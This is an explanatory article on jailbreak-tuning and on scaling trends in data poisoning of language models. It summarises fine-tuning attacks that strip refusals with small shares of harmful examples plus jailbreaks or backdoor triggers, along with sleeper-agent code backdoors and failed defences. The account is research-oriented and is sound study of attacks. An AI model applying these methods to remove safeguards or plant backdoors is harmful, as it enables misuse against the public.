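# Jailbreak-tuning and the effect of model size on data poisoning in language model fine-tuning

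## What are data poisoning and jailbreak-tuning, and what did the researchers set out to test?

Data poisoning is the presence of harmful or corrupted examples in a machine learning model's training data, whether deliberate or accidental. Jailbreak-tuning is a way of exploiting it in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In jailbreak-tuning, an attacker further trains a finished model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak, then uses the same jailbreak when querying the model. Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, introduced the method in 2024. They also tested whether larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones. They reported that larger models generally do, and that adding the jailbreak removes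 refusals far more completely than training on harmful examples alone.

### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, that turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of what it knows, including plenty that a chatbot should not hand out on request. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer that the trainer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out the objective. Given standing instructions s, a user's message u and a target answer a for each example i, find the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

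−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Minimising this sum makes the target answers as probable as possible. Nothing in it protects anything else that the model has learned.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and fine-tune it. For closed models, some companies sell access to a fine-tuning API. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on it, and the customer can query the fine-tuned model without receiving the weights.

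Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. Developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Much of what this training adds can be a habit of starting answers with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to a small chat model from Meta, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found that 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when the researchers forced its answers to begin with a short apology and refusal, that rate fell to 2.1%.

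Training stops at that point for two reasons. People who write model answers almost never begin a harmful reply and then break off to refuse, so the model sees few if any examples of recovering. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself produces, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to penalize. Because the refusal habit depends on the first few tokens, it is also quick to erase. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, those tokens produced the largest errors and so the largest corrections. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

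The damage from harmless data is harder to explain. One possible explanation is forgetting, where new training overwrites old. Another is that some harmless examples happen to push the weights directly against safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second idea in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by training models on harmless examples that conflicted strongly with safety, conflicted weakly, or were not selected for conflict. Safety collapsed to a comparable degree each time. After training on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly everything gave unsafe answers in up to 85.7% of tests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

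They suggest that safety training mostly connects recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The model recognises the request in its middle layers, and a narrow pathway near the output turns that recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning disturbs this pathway. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. A few safety examples restored refusals, which suggests the model could still recognise harm.

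*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason why such damage is hard to predict. The updates for an unrelated task look harmless at first because they run almost at right angles to the directions that safety depends on, but the curvature of the loss landscape then bends training towards those directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples shifted the internal directions the model uses for refusal, rather than merely leaving them unused. That experiment used harmful data, while Guo and colleagues used harmless data, so both accounts may be right for the kind of data they used.

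### The attacks that came before

Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo responsive to nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the examples did not cover. Llama-2-7B-Chat was similarly vulnerable. The developers of such models had used thousands or millions of examples to make them safe. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no harmful content also weakened both models' safety, though less.

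FAR.AI's work in this area starts with *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), which tested the fine-tuning service for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Unlike the GPT-3.5 service, this one screened datasets, and it rejected the openly harmful ones the researchers submitted. Fine-tuning on harmless data still raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to as much as 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, on test prompts chosen to draw out answers. The researchers' summary also says that as few as 15 harmful examples can remove GPT-4's core safeguards. In that experiment, the 15 examples were hostile answers about the politician Hillary Clinton, made up about 0.7% of the training set, and taught the model to spread misinformation about her. This is good evidence that a tiny fraction of bad data can plant a specific bias, but it does not show that 15 examples make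 GPT-4 comply with harmful requests in general.

### From jailbreaks to jailbreak-tuning

A jailbreak changes only the prompt. The attacker needs just a chat window, and the developer can respond by training the model against that prompt or filtering it out. A fine-tuning attack requires more access and changes the model's weights, so its effects persist across all later queries. Even a perfect defence against jailbreak prompts would not prevent fine-tuning attacks.

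Jailbreaks also tend to make a model worse at the task, so that it agrees to help but gives vague or garbled answers. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning may avoid this trade-off, which would make it more useful to an attacker who wants competent help.

Jailbreak-tuning changes both the prompt and the model's weights, making the model unusually susceptible to one particular jailbreak. In the baseline, raw harm tuning, the training set contains harmful requests with compliant answers. For jailbreak-tuning, the researchers add a jailbreak to each of these requests and adjust the answers where the jailbreak calls for it. After training, they add the same jailbreak to the test questions.

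The addition can be an arbitrary phrase that has no effect on an ordinary model, rather than a working jailbreak. The result is then a backdoor, meaning behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers had mostly been interested in backdoors as a way to hide an attack, because the model looks normal to anyone who does not know the trigger. They had only more recently begun to ask whether backdoors could also make the attack more harmful.

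To separate the effects of the jailbreak and the fine-tuning, Murphy and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on models with no harmful fine-tuning and on models after raw harm tuning. If a jailbreak worked as well in either case, jailbreak-tuning would not need a separate name. They do not claim to know why training on the jailbreak helps so much. The accounts of fragile refusals above explain why fine-tuning works at all, but not why one set of harmful examples works better than another.

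### Three ways for bad data to get in

The second strand of the research examined how model size affects poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied three situations that differ in how much control an attacker has over the data. For each, they built a dataset of 5,000 examples and varied the poisoning rate, the share of examples that are harmful, from zero to 2% (100 examples).

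Attackers have the most control over the training data in malicious fine-tuning, where a customer of a fine-tuning API assembles the training set to produce a model without safeguards. The researchers simulated this by combining passages from books with a small number of harmful requests and compliant answers. Jailbreak-tuning also takes place in this setting.

An outsider who contaminates data has less control, because they never touch the training run and can only publish material on the web in the hope that a developer will collect it. The motivating example is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until some condition holds. Using a modified dataset from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the FAR.AI group mixed examples in which the prompt gave the year as 2024 and the code was secure with examples in which the prompt gave the year as 2025 and the code contained a security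 flaw.

The remaining situation, imperfect curation, involves no attacker. For example, a company that wants a politically balanced model to edit news articles could collect articles it believes are balanced but end up with too many from one side, even though each article might be legitimate on its own. To simulate this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 of the questions for testing.

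The first of these simulations is close to the real threat, since a malicious customer would do roughly what the researchers did. The other two resemble their real counterparts less closely. A skewed news archive would be subtler than uniformly hostile answers about one man. An outsider who plants pages on the web mainly threatens the enormous datasets that developers scrape. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the poisoning rate in those datasets could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest non-zero rate they tested.

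### Scoring the harm

Counting refusals is the easy way to measure an attack, and it misleads. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The model had stopped refusing, but it was not helping. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses a second language model as a judge. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

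score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose the judge rates an answer that is not a refusal 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness. The 4 becomes (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 and the 5 becomes 1, so the score is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings, and an answer that is not a refusal scores 0 if both ratings are 1.

The judge's scores agree well with human ratings. On 1,361 answers that human raters had also scored, Souly and colleagues found an average error of 0.077 on the 0-to-1 scale, while searching the text for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and Murphy and colleagues, who used 60 StrongREJECT questions in six categories of harm, state that the score does not check whether answers are correct or comprehensive. The questions are also moderately difficult by design, so a person with internet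 access should be able to write a good answer within an hour. A score near 1 therefore means that a model's refusals are gone, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous help the model could give on a hard problem.

The other two datasets needed their own scales from −1 to 1. For political bias, 1 is a maximally specific and persuasive answer against Biden, and −1 is an equally specific and persuasive one in his favour. For code, 1 is good code with the security flaw, −1 is good code without it, and 0 is a useless answer.

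Bowen and colleagues compare models by their learned overall score, which is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before. The subtraction matters because models start at different levels. In the 2023 tests by Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-3.5 went from 4.33 out of 5 to 4.84 after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, while GPT-4 went from 1.07 to 4.6 after fine-tuning on harmless data. Their final scores were similar, but GPT-3.5 gained 0.51 and GPT-4 gained 3.53. The drawback is that a high starting score limits the possible gain. A model that starts at 0.8 on the StrongREJECT scale cannot gain more than 0.2, so a low learned overall score can come from a robust model or from one that was already harmful before fine-tuning.

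### One project, several titles

The publications are easy to confuse because one paper has had three titles and part of it later became a different paper. It appeared as a preprint in August 2024 under the title *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. The title had become *Data Poisoning in LLMs: Jailbreak-Tuning and Scaling Laws* by 30 October 2024, when FAR.AI published *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a plain-language account by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024). The version in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, dated 11 April 2025, is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025). Its abstract no longer includes the term jailbreak-tuning and gives the number of models as 24, compared with 23 in the preprint's abstract. Dillon Bowen was the paper's lead research scientist and led the engineering with Brendan Murphy. Kellin Pelrine, who advised the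 project with Adam Gleave, proposed the hypothesis that larger models would be more vulnerable.

*Jailbreak-Tuning: Models Efficiently Learn Jailbreak Susceptibility*, a second paper devoted to jailbreak-tuning, came out in July 2025 and appeared that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Murphy was lead research engineer, and Bowen managed the project. Pelrine had the original idea, carried out the first successful attacks on all the closed models, and directed the work. This paper has the fullest evidence on jailbreaks, while the evidence on model size is in the first paper, which articles from late 2024 often cite for both.

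## How much does adding a jailbreak to the training data change the result?

The first jailbreak-tuning result was for GPT-4o, then the most powerful model the public could fine-tune. When Bowen and colleagues put harmful test questions to the unmodified model inside a known jailbreak, it refused 94% of them. After they fine-tuned it on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful and contained a jailbreak, the refusal rate fell to 4%.

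That drop combines the effects of the harmful examples and the jailbreak. Separating them requires a second copy of GPT-4o trained on the same examples without the jailbreak, but OpenAI's screening disabled such copies. The researchers therefore used the older GPT-4. They trained one copy on plain harmful examples and another on examples with the jailbreak, then queried each copy with and without it. The models refused by far the fewest requests when both the training examples and the query contained the jailbreak. Adding it only to the query produced part of this effect. The copy trained on the jailbreak still refused most requests when the query lacked it, so the jailbreak also acted as a backdoor trigger.

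In the early data, jailbreak-tuning had a larger advantage when training was shorter. Murphy and colleagues report that, for GPT-4 with 2% harmful data, refusals were 60 percentage points lower with jailbreak-tuning than with raw harm tuning after three epochs (passes through the training set), and 37 points lower after five. The gap in StrongREJECT score, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.51 to 0.27.

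### Ten attacks on seven models

To test whether the effect was general, Murphy and colleagues attacked seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions; Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash; and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each main training run mixed 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones and lasted three epochs. The average run cost $50.

They sorted the additions to the prompt into four families. Backdoors are arbitrary triggers. Style modulation asks for a particular tone or manner, which doesn't weaken an ordinary model's safeguards. The other two families contain real jailbreaks and take their names from earlier work by Alexander Wei and colleagues. Mismatched generalization uses inputs that the model can handle but its safety training didn't cover, such as ciphers and languages with little written text. Competing-objectives prompts set the model's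 training to be helpful against its training to be safe.

The researchers tested ten combinations of training and prompting. They queried the untuned models with no jailbreak added, with mismatched-generalization prompts and with competing-objectives prompts, and did the same after raw harm tuning. The other four combinations used jailbreak-tuning, one for each jailbreak family.

Competing-objectives tuning did best, with scores of about 0.8 or more. At 95% confidence, it was the most effective attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku, and among the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude has no raw harm score for comparison because screening blocked those runs, so the evidence that the jailbreak itself made the difference comes from the OpenAI and Google models.

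Harmless additions had a more surprising effect. Raw harm tuning took GPT-4o to a score of about 0.35, and adding a style instruction to the same examples raised that to 0.7 or more, even though such an instruction contains no argument against the model's safeguards. Models tuned with mismatched generalization often complied, but their answers scored poorly, probably because writing in a cipher or an unfamiliar language lowered the quality of the answers. Murphy and colleagues expect this weakness to fade as models get better at both.

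Jailbreak prompts did much less without fine-tuning. Several of the stronger published jailbreaks were tested on untuned models, and none reached a score of 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the others. This comparison slightly understates what the prompts can do, because each was tried only once and some of these methods depend on repeated attempts.

Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in tuning. If this holds up, an attacker could search for good candidates by prompting, without fine-tuning on each one, and a developer could find the same candidates first and train against them. But most of the jailbreaks barely worked as prompts, so few points support the upper end of the trend. There was also an exception in GPT-4. With 0.5% harmful data and three epochs, a competing-objectives jailbreak scored 0.36, while a style instruction that isn't a jailbreak scored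 0.46. Bowen and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024 and suggested that the worst attacks might use prompts adapted to fine-tuning rather than jailbreaks designed for chat.

Murphy and colleagues used 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to test whether fine-tuning made the models less capable as well as more compliant. GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy under every kind of fine-tuning. The other three OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. Exam questions are only a stand-in for skill at harmful tasks, but those three models showed no sign of the loss of quality that usually comes with jailbreak prompts.

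Murphy and colleagues also tested how training settings interact with the choice of attack on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They varied the poisoning rate, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of epochs. Ten harmful examples among 4,990 harmless ones could be enough to remove refusal almost entirely. Earlier work had already broken models with ten harmful examples, but without mixing in harmless data.

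In these runs, no attack had much effect with very gentle training, and all of them reached the top of the scale with very aggressive training. In between, the competing-objectives jailbreaks were clearly ahead, while the backdoor sometimes did better than raw harm tuning and sometimes worse.

### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Murphy and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 paper that more recent models "appear to be becoming even more vulnerable". The only pair they discuss in any detail is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the newer model much more susceptible than the older one.

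Seven models from three companies are too few to establish a trend over time. Only one is from Anthropic, so it can't be compared with an older or newer model from the same company. The four OpenAI models cover two generations, with two sizes in each. Comparisons across companies can't isolate the effect of age, because the models also differ in other ways, including size, safety training and the fine-tuning service. Even within the Gemini pair, the newer model may just be better at learning from fine-tuning.

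In a side experiment, Murphy and colleagues retrained both Gemini models on harmful examples only. The older model's score rose by around 50 percentage points over its result at a 2% poisoning rate. The score of the newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose by only 10 to 20 points because it was already near the maximum. The gap between the models therefore shrank by roughly 30 to 40 points once the older one had enough harmful data. Gemini 2.0 Flash needed less harmful data to lose its safeguards, which is a weakness in a service that limits how much of that data gets through, but it is weak evidence for a claim about newer models in general.

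### Why might the jailbreak help?

Murphy and colleagues have no complete answer. The explanations on offer are hypotheses, and the experiments so far do not separate them.

Bowen and colleagues suggested that jailbreaks exploit areas where safety training is already weak, so fine-tuning has less to undo. This fits both the link between a jailbreak's strength as a prompt and its strength in tuning, and the finding that GPT-4 became more susceptible to the jailbreak after raw harm tuning, without having trained on it. *JailbreakLens* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. It traced the components that push a model towards refusing or agreeing, and found that jailbreak prompts generally weaken the refusal signal and strengthen the agreement signal, though for some kinds of jailbreak only the strengthening was pronounced. Fine-tuning on such prompts might therefore start with refusal already partly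 suppressed. This is an extrapolation, since *JailbreakLens* studied prompts and not jailbreak-tuning.

Weak spots cannot explain why a style instruction or a meaningless trigger would help. Bowen and colleagues proposed that these triggers help by focusing the attack. A model trained on plain harmful examples has to change how it treats harmful requests in general. If every harmful example contains a trigger, the model can instead learn to comply only when the trigger appears, leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. GPT-4's continued refusals when the jailbreak was missing are consistent with this explanation. In a preliminary test, tuning with a trigger that was not a jailbreak gave a result between those of raw harm tuning and jailbreak-tuning, as one would expect if focus accounts for part of the effect and the weak spot for the rest.

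The Llama and Qwen results don't fit this second idea well, because a backdoor should have focused the attack in those models too. Murphy and colleagues guess that the benefit depends on how strong the model is, but they did not test this, and two 8-billion-parameter models are not enough to show whether it is true.

They also point to a parallel in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave well beyond that task. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about topics such as power and harm. The effect was far greater when a backdoor was present, which fits the idea that triggers can make an attack more severe.

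The parallel with emergent misalignment is limited, because a backdoor that amplifies one kind of damage may not amplify the other. Betley and colleagues used a jailbreak-tuned model as a comparison, and it had a different problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving worse in open-ended settings. Jailbreak-tuning removes the refusals. StrongREJECT consists of direct requests, so a high score on it doesn't show whether a jailbreak-tuned model has changed in any other way.

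### A test with no limit on harmful data

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measured tamper resistance, meaning how well safeguards survive changes to a model's weights or internal activations. Three of its authors, including Kellin Pelrine, work at FAR.AI, so it is not an independent replication.

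Three of the attacks were forms of jailbreak-tuning (backdoor, style modulation and competing objectives). Another three used ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Of these, one updated all the weights, one used LoRA (which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights), and one used harmful data in French. Two more attacks fine-tuned on harmless text, and the last altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

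The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes models that agree to every request but are too impaired to carry it out. Without it, the search picked settings that cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18% under one of the attacks.

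Competing-objectives tuning came first on 14 of the 21 models. If all nine attacks were equally good, each would win about two or three times, so this is unlikely to be luck. However, the models are not 21 independent tests, because five are modified versions of the same Llama model. The average margin was also tiny, with competing-objectives tuning scoring 0.84, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights 0.82 and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning 0.81. The fairest baseline is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, because the jailbreak-tuning attacks also used LoRA.

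Setting these averages beside the GPT-4 results at a 0.5% poisoning rate shows how much the conditions matter:

| Addition to the harmful examples | GPT-4, 0.5% harmful data, three epochs | 21 open-weight models, all data harmful, best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.81 (LoRA) |
| Backdoor | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Style modulation | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Competing objectives | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The columns differ in both models and conditions, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the change in results. Still, the style instruction went from the best attack in the first column to the worst in the second, where the backdoor also did no better than plain harmful examples.

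There are good reasons to expect the gap to shrink. When only 2% of the data is harmful, each harmful example needs to have a large effect, so adding a jailbreak helps if it makes the harmful behavior easier to learn. Hossain and colleagues trained on up to 1,350 harmful examples with no harmless ones mixed in, which is more than enough to remove refusals without a jailbreak. They also searched for the best settings for each attack, whereas Murphy and colleagues had mostly compared attacks at the same fixed settings, which makes a slower method look weaker than it could be. And once several attacks score above 0.8 on a scale that stops at 1, none of them can score much higher than the others.

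Removing the harmless data is probably not enough on its own to eliminate the difference between jailbreak-tuning and raw harm tuning. When Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on purely harmful data, jailbreak-tuning still did more damage, except with a cipher that the model failed to learn. They did not search for the best settings in that test. The longer training and the search for the best settings may matter as much as removing the harmless data.

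The results suggest that adding a jailbreak to the training data mostly makes harmful fine-tuning more efficient. This helps customers of a fine-tuning API a great deal, because they can slip only a few harmful examples into each job and pay for every attempt. It helps little if someone has the weights, a thousand harmful examples and time to experiment.

### Larger models and attempted defences

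Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models, with 30 combinations of settings for each attack. Ordinary harmful LoRA fine-tuning took Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. It took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Competing-objectives tuning took Qwen3-32B to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. They did not try jailbreak-tuning on the 70B model. These runs are strong evidence that the vulnerability is not limited to small models, but weaker evidence on whether size makes it worse, partly because the ordinary fine-tuning runs on the large models used only 64 harmful examples.

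Scores can also rise with size for reasons unrelated to safeguards. After the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion version averaged 0.84, though they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

None of the defences withstood the attacks. Hossain and colleagues first tested five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the weights released with each defence's original paper. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training to make the safeguards more resistant to them, had the clearest effect. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But it also left the model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unhardened model, and only part of that loss occurred because the model failed to give answers in the requested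 format.

They then reimplemented seven defences and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two chat models, four defences left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still allowed average scores of 0.70 or more. Some of these results may reflect how the team applied the methods rather than the methods themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for one of the two damaging defences harmed the model's abilities just as much.

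Defences worked better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect, against this weaker attack. The score on Qwen3-8B after the attack then fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, scores were still 0.82 or higher with every version of the two defences they tuned. The weaker attack resembles what a customer of a fine-tuning API can do, but it used ordinary harmful examples. They did not repeat it with jailbreak-tuning, which has its largest advantage when harmful data is scarce and training is short.

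## Do larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster?

Hossain and colleagues attacked only two models with more than 8 billion parameters, too few to show whether size makes a model easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues had designed their experiment to answer that question. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series: three generations of Meta's Llama, two of Google's Gemma, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and all had already gone through safety training.

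The researchers trained separate copies of each model for five epochs on the three poisoned datasets (harmful answers, political bias and the code backdoor), with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 harmful examples out of 5,000. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision, to fit the largest models onto a few graphics cards.

### The size of the effect

Larger models generally ended up with higher scores. To measure by how much, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression, which can be written as

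learned overall score = αₛ + γₚ + β log N

Here N is the number of parameters, αₛ is a separate baseline for each model series, and γₚ is a separate adjustment for each poisoning rate. Because each series has its own baseline, the regression compares a large Llama with a small Llama rather than with a small Qwen. The slope β is the average rise in the score when log N goes up by one.

| Poisoned data | Slope after one epoch | Slope after five epochs | p-value after five epochs | Implied rise for a model ten times larger |
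|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.055 |

The last column depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state. Each mark on the size axis of its main graph is about 2.72 times the previous one, which suggests natural logarithms. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so a 70-billion-parameter model should gain about 0.063 × 2.303 = 0.145 more on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series. Given the standard error of 0.020, the difference could be roughly 0.05 to 0.24. The other two scores run from −1 to 1, so their gains are even smaller relative to the scale.

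A p-value is the chance of getting a slope at least this far from zero if model size made no difference. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the code backdoor result could be noise. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found that safety training is worse at removing sleeper-agent behaviour from larger models. Bowen and colleagues warn that such behaviour may become easier to insert as well as harder to remove as models grow, but the claim about insertion rests on this slope, so the uncertainty weakens their warning.

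*Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) called the relationship a scaling law. The published version calls it a scaling trend, which is more accurate. A scaling law is a fitted equation, often a power law, that predicts a quantity over a wide range. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found such laws for how a language model's prediction error falls with size, data and computing power, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The poisoning regression gives only a direction and an average steepness. Its largest model is 48 times the size of its smallest, and each series contributes an average of three sizes. The score also can't exceed 1, so the straight line can't continue indefinitely, and its slope is no basis for a forecast about a model with trillions of parameters.

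The experiment doesn't distinguish between larger models learning harmful behaviour faster and ending up more harmful, because the researchers measured how much each model had learned after a fixed amount of training. For harmful answers, the slope was already 0.062 after two epochs and hardly changed after that, so the small models were not catching up. But the training schedule shrank the updates towards zero by the end, and longer training might have closed the gap.

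Some of the slope may also come from larger models writing better. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, this gave the larger Qwen3 model a higher score than the smaller one, although the two refused about equally often. Subtracting the starting score doesn't remove this effect, because a model that refuses scores zero at the start however capable it is. Bowen and colleagues chose a measure that combines willingness and ability to help because misuse requires both. That makes sense for estimating risk, but it means the slope is not direct evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals more easily in larger models.

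### The Gemma 2 exception

Larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had no prior reason to single out this series and noticed it because its slope was the lowest of the eight series. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, because it is lowest partly by chance.

They corrected for this with a Bayesian shrinkage estimator. It assumes that the true slopes of the eight series come from a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and it estimates both from the data. Each series' slope then moves towards the mean, and noisier estimates move further. In the simple case where the errors are independent,

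corrected slope = w × estimated slope + (1 − w) × μ₀, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + standard error²)

After five epochs, the corrected Gemma 2 slopes were −0.063 for harmful answers (96.2% probability that the true slope was negative), −0.141 for political bias (more than 99.9%) and −0.011 for the code backdoor (63.7%). The slope for harmful answers is as steep as the overall trend but has the opposite sign.

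A non-Bayesian correction in the preprint also gave 95% intervals entirely below zero for harmful answers and political bias after five epochs. But the two methods don't always agree. After one epoch on harmful answers, the Bayesian method put the probability of a negative slope above 99.9%, while the non-Bayesian interval ran from −0.067 to 0.060. The reversal looks real for two of the datasets, but I would not rely on the exact probabilities.

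The preprint offers two explanations. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The other is that the small versions are unusually vulnerable, rather than the large ones unusually robust. This fits the finding that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size. If this explanation is right, Gemma 2 has no defence for other developers to copy. The published paper keeps only the second of these explanations.

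Without Gemma 2, the overall slope is statistically significant on all three datasets at every epoch, except for a borderline result after one epoch on the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues find this concerning because other developers may not reproduce whatever made Gemma 2 different. But dropping the series with the lowest slope after seeing the results raises the average slope, which is the same selection problem they had just corrected for. The figures for all eight series are therefore safer to use.

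### How firm is the inference?

Models in the same series share much of their training, so their results are not independent. Bowen and colleagues allowed for this by clustering, which treats results within a group as related when calculating uncertainty. They describe the groups as individual models in the text, which would make 24 groups, but as model series in the table captions, which would make eight.

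The difference matters because clustering tends to understate uncertainty when there are few groups. The reported p-values are consistent with a normal distribution, which is suitable when there are many groups. For eight groups, a common correction uses a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. This would raise the p-value from 0.001 to about 0.015 for harmful answers and from 0.022 to about 0.056 for political bias. The result for harmful answers is significant either way, but the result for political bias falls just short of significance if the captions are right.

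A bigger gap is the lack of a benign control. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from the same number of examples. Larger models may therefore learn harmful behaviour faster because they learn everything faster. Bowen and colleagues mention this explanation, and the possibility that safety training is easier to remove from larger models, but they tested neither. They suggest comparing the slope for harmful behaviour with the slope for harmless behaviour. The political bias data is weak evidence for sample efficiency, since models rarely refuse ordinary questions about a president, which leaves little refusal for fine-tuning to remove.

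If larger models learn harmful behaviour faster, the reason would affect what developers should do. If the cause is sample efficiency, larger models should also learn more from each corrective safety example. If the cause is more fragile safeguards, that advantage may not help much.

Bowen and colleagues also tested whether the trend weakens when harmful data is scarcer. They added the product of log N and the logarithm of the poisoning rate to the regression. A positive coefficient on this term means that size matters less at lower rates. After one epoch on harmful answers, the coefficient was 0.074 (p = 0.001). Assuming natural logarithms again, going from a 2% rate to 0.5% would cut the slope by about 0.10, which is more than the average slope at that stage.

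By the fifth epoch, the interaction coefficient for harmful answers was practically zero. For political bias it changed from 0.048 to −0.064, so model size then mattered more at lower poisoning rates. The code backdoor showed no clear interaction between model size and poisoning rate at any point. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and its non-zero poisoning rates cover only a fourfold range.

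Larger models may learn harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones only after seeing enough harmful examples. At the 0.5% poisoning rate, a model sees 25 harmful examples per epoch, and has seen each one five times by the end of training. But every dataset had 5,000 examples, so a 1% rate always meant 50 harmful ones, and the experiments can't show whether the rate or the number matters.

### A number or a share?

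That distinction matters a great deal to an attacker who plants material on the web. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of it would have to plant more as models grew. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough.

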